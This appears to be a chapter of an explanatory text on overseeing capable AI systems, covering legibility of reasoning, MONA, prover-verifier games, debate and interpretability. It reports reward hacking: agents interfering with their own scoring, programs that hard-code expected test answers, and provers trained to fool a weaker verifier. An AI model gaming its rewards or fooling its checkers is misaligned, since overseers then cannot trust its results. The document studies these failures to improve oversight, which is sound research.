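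*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people could check solutions from a model trained on school mathematics problems and rewarded only for correct answers. During training, the model began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. People who had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct made nearly twice as many errors as they did with solutions from before this training, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

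Evidence from more recent models is mixed. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* tested 14 models on difficult science questions. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often lapsed into nonsensical phrases and random words before giving a clear final answer, while the Claude models' reasoning was more legible. The lapses were more common on harder questions, where an overseer most needs help.

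It is unclear whether the strange text helps models reach correct answers. In the study, cutting off QwQ's reasoning where it became illegible and making the model answer at once raised the number of wrong answers by 36 per cent, but this also removed any readable reasoning that would have followed. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* found that strange passages usually came with a small amount of ordinary reasoning that was enough to solve the problem. The finding about R1 may not be reliable either. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* describes a rerun of the study's code through a different hosting service, and a commenter on it reports difficulty reproducing the finding. Training on outcomes therefore doesn't seem to make poor legibility inevitable, but developers can't assume that a model's reasoning will stay readable.

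Readable reasoning can also mislead, because the reasons a model writes down may not be the ones that determined its answer. And people can't read everything that thousands of running models write, so developers may have a cheaper, weaker model read it. Roytburg (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, argues that existing measures of legibility reward short explanations and overlook thorough ones. A weaker reader may need the obvious steps that an expert might be glad to skip.

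### Rewarding only what an overseer approves in advance

Farquhar and colleagues propose to train systems so that they never learn long strategies their overseers can't follow. Their method, *Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* or MONA, changes what each action is trained to achieve. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action *a* in situation *s* with the highest value of

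r(s, a) + expected later rewards

where r is the immediate reward. MONA replaces this with

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where A is the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later on, made without seeing what actually happens. The system can still make long plans, but only because an overseer thought each step looked promising.

Suppose the programming model can choose between simple and thorough tests, with these invented rewards:

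| Tests written in the first step | Reward for tests | Reward for program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Thorough | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

Ordinary training favours simple tests because they make the second step easier. Under MONA, only the first step's reward counts when the model learns to write tests, and that reward is the same whether or not the tests are simple. The model therefore isn't rewarded for making the second step easier, even if the overseer never notices that simple tests are a problem.

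In the experiment, the MONA model earned a lower measured reward than the ordinary one but wrote better programs, judged by the held-back tests. Both models had received the same scores for each step. Farquhar and colleagues also used a simple grid game in which an agent could gain extra reward by interfering with its own scoring. Agents that planned many moves ahead learned to interfere, while those trained with MONA did not. When the researchers made the overseer's judgements less accurate, agents had to plan further ahead to do the task well, but there was still a range of planning lengths at which they did so without interfering.

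The overseer's approval must not depend on the outcome of a decision. In one test, researchers based approval on the results that a frozen copy of the system later achieved. Reward hacking returned because the trained system learned to exploit the copy.

MONA doesn't prevent reward hacking that takes a single step. In the programming task, a model could write a program that lists the expected answers to the tests. It could also learn to make an action sound better than it is, because approval is part of the reward. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step as large as the overseer can judge accurately, but no larger, and using other methods to catch bad single steps.

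MONA could reduce performance considerably where the best strategies are hard to understand. Farquhar and colleagues say a system trained with it would be very unlikely to find move 37. The professional commentators first took the move for a mistake, so they would presumably have given it a low rating. Still, MONA is less restrictive than human-regularised training. People can often see that an idea is good even if they would never have thought of it, so a system could outperform its overseers by proposing many such ideas. The researchers don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because they think the risks it guards against are still limited and developers can do more to detect reward hacking directly.

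### Training answers that a weaker checker can verify

MONA restricts what a system learns to do. Another approach lets the system find any correct answer but trains it to present the answer in a form that a less capable checker can verify. In formal mathematics, Lean can be the checker, and the system's proof has to satisfy a fixed set of logical rules. For ordinary written solutions, Kirchner and colleagues trained the checker as well as the system.

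The researchers used two models from the GPT-4 family. A large *prover* wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and a small *verifier*, trained with about a thousandth of the prover's computation, estimated whether each solution was right. The prover earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and with wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. The researchers added these wrong solutions to the verifier's training data before the next round, which made the verifier harder to fool in the same way.

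If v(x, z) is the verifier's score for solution *z* to problem *x*, the ideal result would satisfy two conditions:

completeness: the helpful prover's solutions are correct, and v(x, z) = 1

soundness: v(x, z) = 0 for every wrong solution that any similar prover could write

The second condition matters most to an overseer, because a verifier that accepts every good solution is useless if a model of the same ability can also get it to accept bad ones. In practice, Kirchner and colleagues could test the verifier against only a limited number of attacks. They found that it became harder to fool over successive rounds.

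Solutions written for the small verifier were also easier for people to check. By the end, people judged the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as the original model's, although the prover now solved many more problems. But the prover was less accurate than a model trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. According to OpenAI, its accuracy improved only half as much. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the prover's accuracy at about 60 per cent and that of the model trained only for correct answers at about 80 per cent.

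Kim and Lee tried to avoid this loss by dividing the work between two models. A *solver* learns only to get the right answer, and a *translator* rewrites its solution so that a weaker verifier can check it. The translator must keep the solver's answer, but if that answer is wrong, training penalises the translator for making it convincing. On school mathematics problems, 57.0 per cent of the solver's answers were right, as were 56.9 per cent of the translated solutions. A single prover trained in much the same way as Kirchner's got 22.3 per cent right. Kim and Lee suggest that this prover might have done better if it could reason before writing its proof, so the comparison may exaggerate the benefit of using two models. They also didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

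A translated solution may not follow the reasoning that produced the answer, just as OpenAI's Lean code for the Navier–Stokes problem did not follow the written proof. This is acceptable if the overseer only wants to know whether the answer is right, but it is a bigger problem if they want to predict what the system will do next time.

All these experiments used problems with known answers, which the researchers needed to train both the verifier and the prover. The human checkers could also have solved most of the problems themselves with more time. The results therefore show that training can make a correct answer quicker to check, but not that people could check an answer to a problem they couldn't solve. Training may also fail when the verifier is much weaker than the prover. When Kirchner and colleagues used a verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation, training became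 unstable and produced weak, illegible solutions. They suspect that some verifiers are too weak for the method to work, but they couldn't rule out poor settings as the cause.

### Debate between models

Overseers can have two models argue for different answers and then decide between them, instead of relying on one model to make its answer checkable. Each model can improve its chance of winning by pointing out the other's mistakes. If they disagree about a 1,000-step calculation, one can point to the step it disputes, and the overseer has to check only that step. Debate is meant to let a person recognise which side has the better case, even if they could never have found the answer alone.

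Kirchner and colleagues summarise several early experiments on debate. One found that debate didn't make human judges more accurate when their time was limited. Another found that people judged better after a debate than after a *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for the right answer half the time and for a wrong one the other half. A third found that debates could help non-expert judges even when the models were trained only to be persuasive and weren't told which answers were right.

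In most of these studies, the debaters argued about questions on a short story. They had evidence that the judge lacked, and they could share it through verified quotations from the story. Skill, which is a superhuman system's advantage, is much harder to share. In a debate about move 37, one side might show a promising line of play and the other a strong reply. But the stone's value became clear only about 100 moves later, so the debate could easily end in a position that the judge would not know how to evaluate.

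Debate needn't make a system worse at finding answers. But if the judge can't follow any defence of a correct answer, the overseer will reject it or choose a worse one with a clearer argument. Debate also makes each decision slower and more expensive, because it requires a second model and the judge's time.

### Looking inside the network

Overseers would depend less on a system's arguments and explanations if they could examine how it reached a decision. Researchers in *interpretability* are trying to make this possible, and have already found chess concepts in AlphaZero. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, published an essay arguing that neural networks seem opaque largely because researchers have used poor tools and too little imagination.

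Hindustan Times describes one of Cammarata's examples, a neuron in an image-recognition model that responded to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had often cited it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata noticed that it also responded to cats' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, and concluded that it detects pointed objects.

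He then examined GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023, while working at OpenAI, he had interpreted 1.7 per cent of them. Using current AI tools, he now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The margin of error for a sample of that size, about four percentage points, matters less than how well a "main meaning" predicts what a neuron does, because a description can fit most of the cases a researcher looks at and miss the rare one that causes harm. If the estimate holds across the model, about 92,000 neurons would have no single main meaning.

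Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, doubts that researchers can be sure they know everything a neuron does. A neuron for pointed objects might play a quite different role when another neuron is also active. The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of neurons. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, and the most advanced models have millions of neurons. It is too early to say whether Cammarata's approach will work on models of that size.

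The Go research gives a modest example of what interpretability can do. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations for two positions that differed by one stone, which completed a ring in one of them. The activations were similar in the earlier layers, but a few groups differed sharply at layer 26. Training on attack positions changed the same groups. These findings narrowed the search for the cause of a mistake the researchers already knew about. Finding an unknown weakness this way would be much harder, because they would not know which positions to compare.

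Examining a trained network doesn't change its performance, but blocking decisions based on the findings can make the system less useful. Overseers who block a decision only when they find a bad reason for it lose little, but they may miss dangers they can't interpret. If they instead block every decision they can't fully explain, they will also reject some of the good, unfamiliar decisions that they wanted a superhuman system for.
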